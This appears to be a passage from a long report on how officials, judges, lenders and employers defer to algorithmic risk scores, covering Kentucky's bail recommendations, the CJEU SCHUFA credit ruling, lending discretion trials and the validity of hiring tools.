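Luck could also explain some of the difference. The main estimate in the earlier version of *Better Together?* was about twice its standard error, and estimates that only just reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the true effect. The Northampton trial supports the general claim that scores can help, but it does not replicate the fall in injuries.

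### Does modest validity make a score harmful?

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a risk score will do harm. The Colorado score was often wrong about individuals. Even a child with the highest score, 20, had a slightly better than even chance of staying out of foster care, according to the model. A common argument against such tools is that a score this inaccurate must lead to bad decisions, but that assumes officials will do what the score suggests, and in Colorado they mostly didn't. Children still appear to have benefited from the score, even though it gave workers almost no information they could not have looked up.

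The trials' results are less reassuring about weaker tools, because the Colorado tool ranked people better than VioGén or most criminal justice instruments do. Colorado's teams also had safeguards that many officials lack. Their training included examples of high scores that they should not act on, they knew that the model did not use the new allegation, and all members of a team had to agree on a decision.

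Accuracy matters more where officials act on the score, as supervisors in Northampton did. The extra placements there may have protected children if those with the highest scores were in real danger. But if children scored high mainly because agencies already knew their families well, some may have entered foster care because of a poor prediction.

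## Bail recommendations in Kentucky and who takes the blame

Officials may follow a prediction even when they doubt it, because it will protect them if the decision turns out badly. This is an example of accountability shifting, which means moving blame for a decision from one person or body to another, or to the model. Some of the best evidence that it affects decisions comes from Kentucky, where judges already had risk scores when the state legislature added a recommendation in 2011 about how to use them.

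### A recommendation added to an old score

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Under the version introduced in March 2011, a court employee interviewed each arrested person and answered twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a pending case added seven points and a prior felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The employee then phoned a judge, who could hear the risk level but not the total. The judge decided within a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

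House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. It recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The formula did not change, and it did not imply that 13 points was a safe level for release. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that 90% of cases scored low or moderate, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. A recommendation that matched their existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature set the cutoff at 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail.

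### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, a period when the formula did not change. She excluded offences for which the new law required police to issue a citation rather than make an arrest, since that change could have altered the mix of defendants. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose 15 percentage points relative to the trend among high-risk defendants, from a base of 31%.

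Some of the rise could have come from the score itself. Before the law, judges could decide without hearing the risk level, but afterwards they had to consider it.

To separate the two, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the high-risk line. Someone with 13 points poses almost the same risk as someone with 14, but a judge hears "moderate" for one and "high" for the other. After June 2011, only the first also came with a recommendation. The gap between them in release without money bail was

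- before the law: ωL + F = 6.5 points
- after the law: R + L + F = 12.7 points.

R is the effect of the recommendation, and L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". F reflects prior felony convictions, which are more common just above the cutoff. ω is the share of cases in which judges already used the risk level before the law. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives R + (1 − ω)L = 6.2 points.

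Albright estimated ω at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. L is therefore at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1 points, and R is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the high-risk line avoided money bail, so the recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases.

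She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk points. A judge could see without a formula that these defendants were low-risk. Even so, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The main weakness is that Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. The 80% figure also assumes that judges used the risk level equally often at both lines. But the misdemeanour result does not depend on either calculation and supports the same conclusion.

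### How a recommendation changes the choice

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the consequences judges faced for mistakes. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. McKay describes the case of Keith White, whom police arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay. He spent 83 days in jail before his trial, and no record can show whether that was necessary.

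Suppose a judge thinks a defendant can't afford bail and has a 20% chance of reoffending if released. She expects 10 units of blame if she releases him and he reoffends, and 1 unit if she jails him, perhaps from a complaint about the crowded jail. The legislature then recommends release. Now she expects only 4 units of blame if he reoffends, because she can say she followed the legislature's recommendation.

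| | No recommendation | Release recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reoffending | 20% | 20% |
| Blame if he reoffends | 10 | 4 |
| Expected blame for release | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Blame for jailing him | 1 | 1 |
| Choice with less blame | Jail | Release |

The judge has learned nothing about the defendant, but her choice changes. Without the recommendation she releases people whose risk is below 10% (1 ÷ 10). With it, she releases people whose risk is below 25% (1 ÷ 4), and everyone between those two figures gets a different decision. In Albright's version of the model, money bail leads to jail only some of the time. The judge is lenient when

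p × B < q × D,

where p is the chance of misconduct after release, B the blame for it, q the chance that the defendant can't pay, and D the blame for jailing him.

A recommendation to detain would have the opposite effect. If ignoring it raised the blame for a bad release to 20 units, the judge would release only people whose risk was below 5%.

A worthless score would protect the judge from blame as well as an accurate one, as long as the public accepted the recommendation as an excuse. A high rate of agreement with a tool may therefore be weak evidence that officials trust its predictions.

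A judge who fears blame only for crimes by people she releases will jail too many people, and a recommendation that shifts some of that blame away from her can offset the fear. How much it should offset the fear depends on how bad a needless detention is compared with a crime by someone on release. If a fair weighing of the two put the line for detention at 15%, the recommendation in the example would lead the judge to release some people she should have held.

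### Is it really blame?

Albright's results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because she didn't measure how much blame judges expected. If the recommendation had mattered only as information about risk, it should have had little effect, since judges could already hear the risk level. But judges may also have changed their decisions because they learned from the law what elected legislators wanted. Some may have followed the recommendation to avoid having to give a reason for departing from it, although a two-word reason was enough. Risk assessments can also change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations, as they did in laboratory work by Ben Green and Yiling Chen cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026).

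Elections test more directly whether blame matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, which growing trust in the algorithm would not explain. The extra caution had little effect on how often defendants offended or missed court dates.

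Albright also gives examples of officials who talked about recommendations in terms of blame. When New York tried to reduce its use of bail, judges routinely said in court that they released people only "because the law forced them to". In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man given low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. These are anecdotes, but they illustrate both halves of the payoff example, in which officials can deflect blame by following a recommendation and attract it by departing from one.

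Albright cites a 2024 study by David Hausman, who found that US immigration officers released half as many people after their risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman, unlike Albright, could not separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the predictions.

### Which judges ignored the default

Albright's figures imply that judges still rejected Kentucky's recommendation in a little over half of the low- and moderate-risk cases. A 2018 American Constitution Society brief by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac reports that the median judge overruled it about two-thirds of the time, and that this rate varied enormously among judges.

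This variation produced a racial gap. In an earlier draft of her paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally. Afterwards, white defendants in this group were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail, even though everyone in it had the same recommendation. Black defendants' somewhat higher average scores explained only a small part of the overall gap. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap across all risk levels would have been 3.3 points instead of 9.3.

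Most of the racial gap in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a few the share is above 30%. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. Albright suggests that these elected judges may have thought the recommendation protected them less from political blame in racially mixed places. She does not test that idea, and the main text of the 2025 version leaves out the racial analysis.

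Stevenson, who studied the reform first, also attributed the racial pattern mainly to differences between places. She told The Intercept (2020) that judges may interpret "moderate risk" differently depending on a defendant's race. If so, some bias would re-enter the decision through a label that looks neutral.

The change did not last either. The Intercept reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that this rise eroded as judges returned to old habits, and that the share of defendants released before trial increased only slightly. A large change in bail terms can have a small effect on the jail population because many defendants manage to post money bail. The erosion also fits the blame explanation, since a judge may stop feeling protected after a few well-publicised failures, but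 it fits equally well with judges losing interest.

The judges may have been right to override so often if they knew things that the formula left out. But another study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022), found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Most judges in that study would therefore have made better predictions by following the recommendation more often, even if they had done so only to protect themselves.

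### Smaller effects in Virginia and Wisconsin

Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing, along with recommendations to keep low-risk offenders out of prison and jail. In a 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter sentences to low-scoring ones. But the published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), reports no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration.

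According to Lee and colleagues, the judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. Youth is a strong predictor of reoffending, but many judges also think a young person is less to blame for a crime. A judge can believe such a score and still have a good reason to depart from it, so it would be a mistake to count that departure as a prediction error or as algorithm aversion.

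Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of one bail score, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges saw the score and its recommendation in only some cases. Lee and colleagues summarise the trial as finding little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' behaviour. One possible reason the result differed from Kentucky's is that a state law offers a judge more protection than advice printed on a score report. The settings also differed in other ways, including how lenient judges had been beforehand.

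Lee and colleagues tested the effect of showing admissions officers at a selective American university a score without a recommendation. They built two equally accurate models that placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the officer saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. A more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. The score came with no cut-off for officers to follow, and they had little use for it as an excuse because they would rarely face public blame for rejecting a good applicant.

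### Whom people hold responsible

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested whether following AI advice reduces blame in medicine. They asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors and read about a doctor who had harmed a patient after receiving advice from an AI system. When the system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice did not protect the doctor in the same way. The first result supports Albright's assumption that following a recommendation can reduce blame.

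People may also escape punishment by handing a task over entirely. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that people avoided punishment more easily when they delegated a decision to a machine than to another person.

There is weaker evidence that people actually feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine. In *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2019), Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel had participants divide money in a joint decision with either another person or a computer, and report no difference in how responsible or guilty they felt. A judge might therefore feel fully responsible for a decision and still expect the public to blame someone else. However, dividing small sums in a laboratory is very different from deciding whether a defendant goes free, and none of these experiments involved public officials deciding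 real cases.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can also fall on a human operator who had little control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts blamed the control-room operators, who had relied on an indicator that showed whether a valve had been sent a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

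Public reactions to automated cars are partly consistent with this. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When both had made an error, people blamed the machine less than the human.

Elish's argument and Albright's can both be right. A Kentucky judge could point to a law the legislature had publicly passed. A hotline worker who follows a faulty score has no such authority to cite, and her employer can reply that the final decision was hers. Being answerable for the decision gives her a reason to check the score carefully if she has the time and information. Otherwise, it only exposes her to blame. Institutions can also be held responsible. In Spain, Stefany González Escarraman's family won a verdict against the state after police rated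 her risk as negligible.

### Do human overseers fix the problem?

Many rules on government algorithms require a person to review the output or make the final decision. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that people generally can't do what these policies ask, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy and recognise its mistakes. The rules then do harm by making a flawed tool look safe. An agency can answer criticism of the tool by pointing to the human in charge, and can blame that person when the tool fails.

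An online experiment with 292 people supports parts of this argument. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova had participants choose between an algorithm's predictions and those of an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and they were 7 percentage points more likely to choose it if they could adjust its answers. But they were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

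The participants were not experts, however, and may have had little to check the algorithm against. Overseers with their own sources of information have done better. Hotline staff in Allegheny County investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low because of a software fault, and Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that advisers at Georgia State University plausibly used information from outside the algorithm to target about two-thirds of their interventions. These cases are evidence that human oversight can work, but they do less to answer Green's complaint that agencies assume it does. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its staff can oversee a tool before adopting it, whereas the evidence from Allegheny County emerged by accident.

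## Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

Credit scores predict better than most of the tools that police forces and courts use, and some lenders follow the score in almost every case. The scores are much less accurate for people who have borrowed little, and a refused applicant may struggle to find out who made the decision.

### How a score is built

A credit bureau collects reports from lenders on what each person has borrowed and repaid, and a scoring model uses them to estimate how likely the person is to default. According to *Credit Scores* (2024), conventional American scores define default as falling at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next two years. The main inputs are the number of accounts, the length of the credit history, past defaults, how much of the available credit the person uses, and the mix of loan types. American rules keep race and income out of the model.

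Scoring companies usually put the result on a logarithmic scale:

score = a + b × ln(odds of repayment).

Adding a given number of points to the score always multiplies the odds of repayment by the same factor. If 40 points doubled the odds, someone with odds of 20 to 1 would score 40 points more than someone with odds of 10 to 1. The lender chooses the cut-off score and may also consider the applicant's income and debts, or what a loan officer has learned about her.

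### Thin files

*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, on Americans who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2017. The score's accuracy depended heavily on what was in the applicant's credit file.

| Credit file | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1–2 accounts | 0.72 |
| 10–14 accounts | 0.85 |
| Past default of 90 days or more | 0.72 |
| No past default | 0.82 |

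For applicants with a "thin" file of one or two accounts, the score is about as accurate as a good criminal justice tool. Minority applicants were roughly twice as likely as others to have a file that thin. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

To include refused applicants in these figures, Blattner and Nelson checked whether those applicants fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. Over 90% of applicants had some other loan. Among approved applicants, default on these loans correlated with default on the mortgage, but it is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default. They also had to infer race from names and addresses, and they used a credit bureau's estimates of income.

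They then tested whether a better model would close the gap. They trained their own models, some on 219 variables, and tried fitting a separate model to each group or giving minority and low-income applicants more weight in the training data. Neither change made much difference. But about half of the gap disappeared when they allowed for differences in what the credit files contained. They concluded that the main problem is missing information, which no algorithm can supply.

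*Credit Scores* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about algorithms. Its machine learning model used the same credit reports as a conventional score and predicted substantially better, with the largest gains for young, low-income and minority borrowers. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Blattner and Nelson's models only matched the accuracy of the commercial score. Their results show that separate models for each group don't help much, but they don't show how far a more accurate model could narrow the gap.

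A newer test also suggests that the choice of model matters. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that its hybrid model had an AUC of 0.87 for all borrowers and 0.84 for those with thin files, compared with 0.78 for thin files using a standard regression. The data came from Zindi, a platform for data science competitions. The model was experimental, so these figures may not carry over to the scores that credit bureaus sell.

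### What noise does near the cut-off

A lender should give a noisy score less weight. If the lender has only the score to go on, its best estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness in Blattner and Nelson's model is

w × score + (1 − w) × group average, where w = V ÷ (V + N).

V is the variance of true creditworthiness within the group and N is the variance of the score's error. Suppose creditworthiness has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the lender approves anyone whose estimate is above 0.5. Suppose also that the error variance is 0.25 for thick files and 1 for thin ones.

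| | Thick file | Thin file |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the score | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Score needed for approval | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Approval chance if true creditworthiness is 0.8 | 64% | 42% |
| Approval chance if true creditworthiness is 0 | 11% | 16% |

The lender in this example gives each score the right weight. Even so, a good applicant with a thin file is a third less likely to get the loan than an equally good applicant with a thick one, and the lender also approves more people it should refuse. Noise matters most for people close to the approval cutoff, because only a large error would change the result for anyone far from it.

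Blattner and Nelson estimated how noise in credit scores affects mortgage approvals. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. In a simulation that made scores equally precise for both groups, minority approvals rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of that gain came from applicants whom lenders would have approved if they had known the applicants' true risk. The gain for low-income applicants was smaller.

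In another simulation, lenders knew only the score. The gap in mistaken refusals widened, so a lender that relied on the score alone would turn away more good applicants from disadvantaged groups. Both results depend on a simplified model with normally distributed errors and no excess profit for lenders.

Refusing someone a loan can also keep her credit file thin. She will have fewer repayments on record, so her next score will be noisy too.

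### Who decided against OQ?

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide who is responsible when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A German bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

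Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

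If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information, and the bank could not have provided it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Hesse's data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which pointed out this gap and referred the question to the CJEU.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not just the lender, must then comply with Article 22. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

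### Deference as a legal fact

The ruling makes SCHUFA's legal duties depend on how far its clients defer to its scores. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that relies heavily on it, but only as evidence at a bank that gives it less weight. A credit agency may not know how much a particular client defers to its scores.

The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law. The CJEU did not measure deference. Like the 95% acceptance rate for Spain's domestic violence ratings, this finding can't show deference by itself, because people with low scores often have other problems that a bank would find in an independent check.

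A better test would compare applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off, as Albright did with defendants in Kentucky. If the approval rate jumps at the cut-off, the score is driving the decision. A bank's own records would usually be enough.

Whether a score counts as a decision depends on how closely clients such as banks follow it, not on how accurate it is. German law does require the data behind a score to be demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method. But the Wiesbaden court doubted that this law could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, because it regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies create them. The law firm Michalsons reports that the CJEU sent that question back to the Wiesbaden court.

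### The right to an explanation

The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a second case, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision.

According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so the person can tell which of her data it used and how. It can't simply refuse by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA had done with OQ. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that a company claiming trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which assesses the claim.

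An explanation of this kind would help someone whose file contains a mistake. It would be less helpful to someone with a short credit history, because she might learn that this lowered her score but not that scores are less accurate for people with short histories.

### When loan staff can depart from the score

The SCHUFA ruling gives lenders and credit agencies a reason to give weight to evidence other than the credit score. Whether that improves lending depends on the staff's knowledge and incentives.

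*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomised trial with BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. Loan officers visited applicants and gathered facts such as how many tables a restaurant served at lunch. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then discussed each application. A consulting firm had built the bank a new credit score entirely from the kind of information officers already collected.

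Over four months, the researchers randomly assigned 1,421 applications at eight branches to three groups. Committees did not see the score for the first group and saw it at the start for the second. For the third group, they made a provisional decision, knowing they would see the score afterwards, and could then change the decision.

Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications and either passed them to a regional manager or sent the officer back for more information. Scores cut that share by 4.6 percentage points. Committees with scores also spent about 45 seconds longer on each application than the average of 4.7 minutes without them. In the third group, about three-quarters of the increase in decisions came before anyone had seen the score, and committees almost never changed a provisional decision after seeing it.

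The committees were therefore not deferring to the score. Paravisini and Schoar think expecting the score gave members a stronger incentive to use what they knew, perhaps because it would make their judgement easier to check. They also suggest the score may have emboldened members, who could point to it if a loan went bad. If so, it protected them from blame, as a recommendation seems to have protected Kentucky's judges.

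The evidence that lending improved is weaker. The randomised comparison found no significant change in defaults, but by the third month committees seemed to have learned to infer the score even when they couldn't see it, which would hide any effect. The study therefore also compared the eight trial branches with eight similar ones. Defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower in the trial branches, against a base of 9.5%, and total lending was unchanged. The fall in defaults is significant only at the 10% level.

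Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the effect of discretion more directly. They studied 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit and subscribe to Credit2B, a service whose neural network recommends a credit limit for each customer. In November 2018 they gave a random half of the companies a slider for adjusting the limit and told them to use it if they had private information.

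Companies that had the slider departed further from the recommendations. They shifted credit between customers without lending more overall. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more in their portfolios than in those of companies without the slider, and their customers' average credit rating from another agency rose by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale.

The improvement came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts, presumably the ones the model had the least data on. For listed companies and for private firms that used social media, the slider made no detectable difference. When several suppliers competed for a customer, companies with the slider took on worse risks, perhaps to win sales. Their orders grew 68% more than the control group's, which is surprisingly large given that total credit did not change. The order figures came partly from customers' own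 projections.

Two months is too short to judge a lending policy, and the researchers had not registered their choice of subgroups in advance. Costello sits on the service's advisory board. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), reports the same main pattern. The trial compared more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine, because companies in the control group could also depart from the recommendations. Across the whole sample, actual credit differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average.

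*Rise of the Machines* describes a randomised experiment in which algorithmic underwriting of car loans produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The difference was greater at approval thresholds where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

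So a hard case is not in itself a reason to trust a loan officer over a score. The suppliers in the slider trial often knew their customers from earlier dealings, whereas a car loan underwriter may have little information beyond the application. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern at a financial technology company that lends to small businesses. Officers there added more profit to an AI model's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, which is hard to put in a database, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

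Training may help too. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question an AI system's recommendations.

### Why lenders check their models

Lenders have better reasons to test predictions than most of the public bodies in earlier sections. They find out within months or a couple of years whether a borrower has defaulted, and the outcome they record is close to the one they care about. They also lose money when the model is wrong, whereas Plainfield's police could ignore useless forecasts with little consequence. A mortgage lender that sells its loans, however, passes on some of the risk.

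Bank supervisors also expect validation, though the American guidance is now explicitly voluntary. In April 2026 the three main federal banking regulators replaced guidance from 2011. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank should generally validate a model before using it, compare its predictions with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. The people who challenge a model should have the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. A bank that buys a model should validate it even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

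The guidance in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI. It creates no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The bulletin also withdraws a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models and announces plans to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

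The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Wrongly refusing an applicant costs the bank only the profit it would have made on the loan, so a bank could manage this risk well even if its score remained unreliable for people with little credit history.

The bank is also unlikely to notice such mistakes because it never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid (the selective labels problem). Checking refused applicants' other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did, is least useful for people who have no other loans. A lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and accepting some extra defaults.

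## Automated screening of job applicants

An employer, like a lender, never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Job performance is also harder to measure than loan repayment. A bank knows exactly who missed a payment, but an employer often relies on a manager's opinion of how well someone does the job.

### What the tools measure

Résumé rankers compare each application with the job posting. Other tests have applicants play short computer games, and vendors often look for people who play like a client's successful employees. Other products infer personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile, or score recorded video interviews. General-purpose language models can also grade applications, and some recruiters reportedly use them for this without their employer's approval.

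A vendor could check any of these tools against how well the people hired went on to do the job, but published checks often use data that is easier to get. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that earlier tests of language models compared the models' choices with human ratings or with the people a firm had already hired. Researchers have also tested video interview software against human raters. A tool can pass such a test by imitating recruiters, including their mistakes.

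The evidence for personality tools can be even weaker. Crystal, which sells personality predictions, advertised 80% accuracy based on comparisons with "verified profiles" and its users' own ratings, according to *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022). Its competitor Humantic AI claimed 80% to 100% accuracy and did not explain how it had measured this.

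### The validity coefficient

Psychologists who study hiring use the validity coefficient, r, which is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. An r of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and an r of 1 means they predict it perfectly.

For two decades the standard estimates of r came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that many of them were considerably too high. The error came from a correction for range restriction. If an employer hires only high scorers, the scores of its staff vary little, and the correlation among them is weaker than it would be among all applicants. The usual correction is

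corrected r = Ur ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1)),

where U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores.

Reviewers of hiring tests adjust the correlation between test scores and job performance upward to account for scores varying less among employees than among applicants. This correction works when the employer used the test to hire. But in about 80% of studies, researchers gave the test to existing employees whom the firm had chosen in other ways, and whose scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' did. Reviewers took the ratio of the standard deviation of applicants' scores to that of employees' scores from the few studies that had data on applicants, and applied it to all the rest. With a ratio of 1.5, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36, even if it needed almost no correction.

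The table gives some of the old and new estimates from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column applies each new estimate to an employer that hires the top-scoring tenth of its applicants, when half of all applicants are suitable.

| Method | r, 1998 | r, revised | Suitable share of hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 79% |
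| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 73% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 71% |
| Conscientiousness test | 0.31 | 0.21 | 65% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 63% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 55% |

Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, now rank highest. In newer data, the figure for cognitive ability tests is lower still, at 0.23. These are averages, and results vary widely between workplaces. In roughly one workplace in ten, a structured interview would have an r below 0.18, and an unstructured one would have no validity. Some psychologists object that the revision mostly removes the old correction, so the true values may be somewhat higher.

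Employers can make up for much of the loss by combining methods. Across all combinations of five common methods, the average r fell only from 0.51 to 0.47. But in 2023, Sackett and colleagues had too little research to give comparable averages for games, recorded video interviews or software that scores essays.

### What a weak score is worth

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and half of them are suitable. If the employer hired at random, about 50 of its 100 hires would be suitable. If it hires the top tenth on a score with an r of 0.2, about 64 will be. The calculation assumes that scores and performance follow normal curves. People in the top tenth score 1.755 standard deviations above average, so their chance of being suitable is about

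Φ(0.2 × 1.755 ÷ √(1 − 0.2²)) = Φ(0.358) ≈ 64%.

Fourteen more good hires in every hundred could easily justify the price of a test, but the score is a very weak guide to any one applicant. Someone who scores higher than 84% of the field has a 58% chance of being suitable, compared with 42% for someone who scores lower than 84%. If the employer picked two applicants at random, the higher scorer would be the better worker only 56% of the time. The test's AUC, a measure also used for risk scores, is about 0.59, lower than the 0.64 for Spain's domestic violence ratings.

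The employer rejects 436 of the 500 suitable applicants. With only 100 jobs, it would have to reject at least 400 of them even if its predictions were perfect. But 48% of the people it rejects are suitable, almost the same share as among all applicants, so a rejection is only very weak evidence that someone couldn't do the job.

### Same person, different score

A score that changes for irrelevant reasons is a poor basis for ranking people. Rhea and colleagues tested Crystal and Humantic AI for this problem in 2020 and 2021, using the résumés and LinkedIn profiles of 94 volunteers. They scored each person twice, changing one thing that shouldn't matter, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. They considered a correlation of 0.90 the bare minimum for decisions about individuals.

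Crystal's scores changed when the researchers submitted the same résumé as plain text instead of a PDF. The correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across its four traits. Scores from a person's résumé and LinkedIn profile had correlations of only 0.23 to 0.53, although Crystal let employers compare candidates scored from either.

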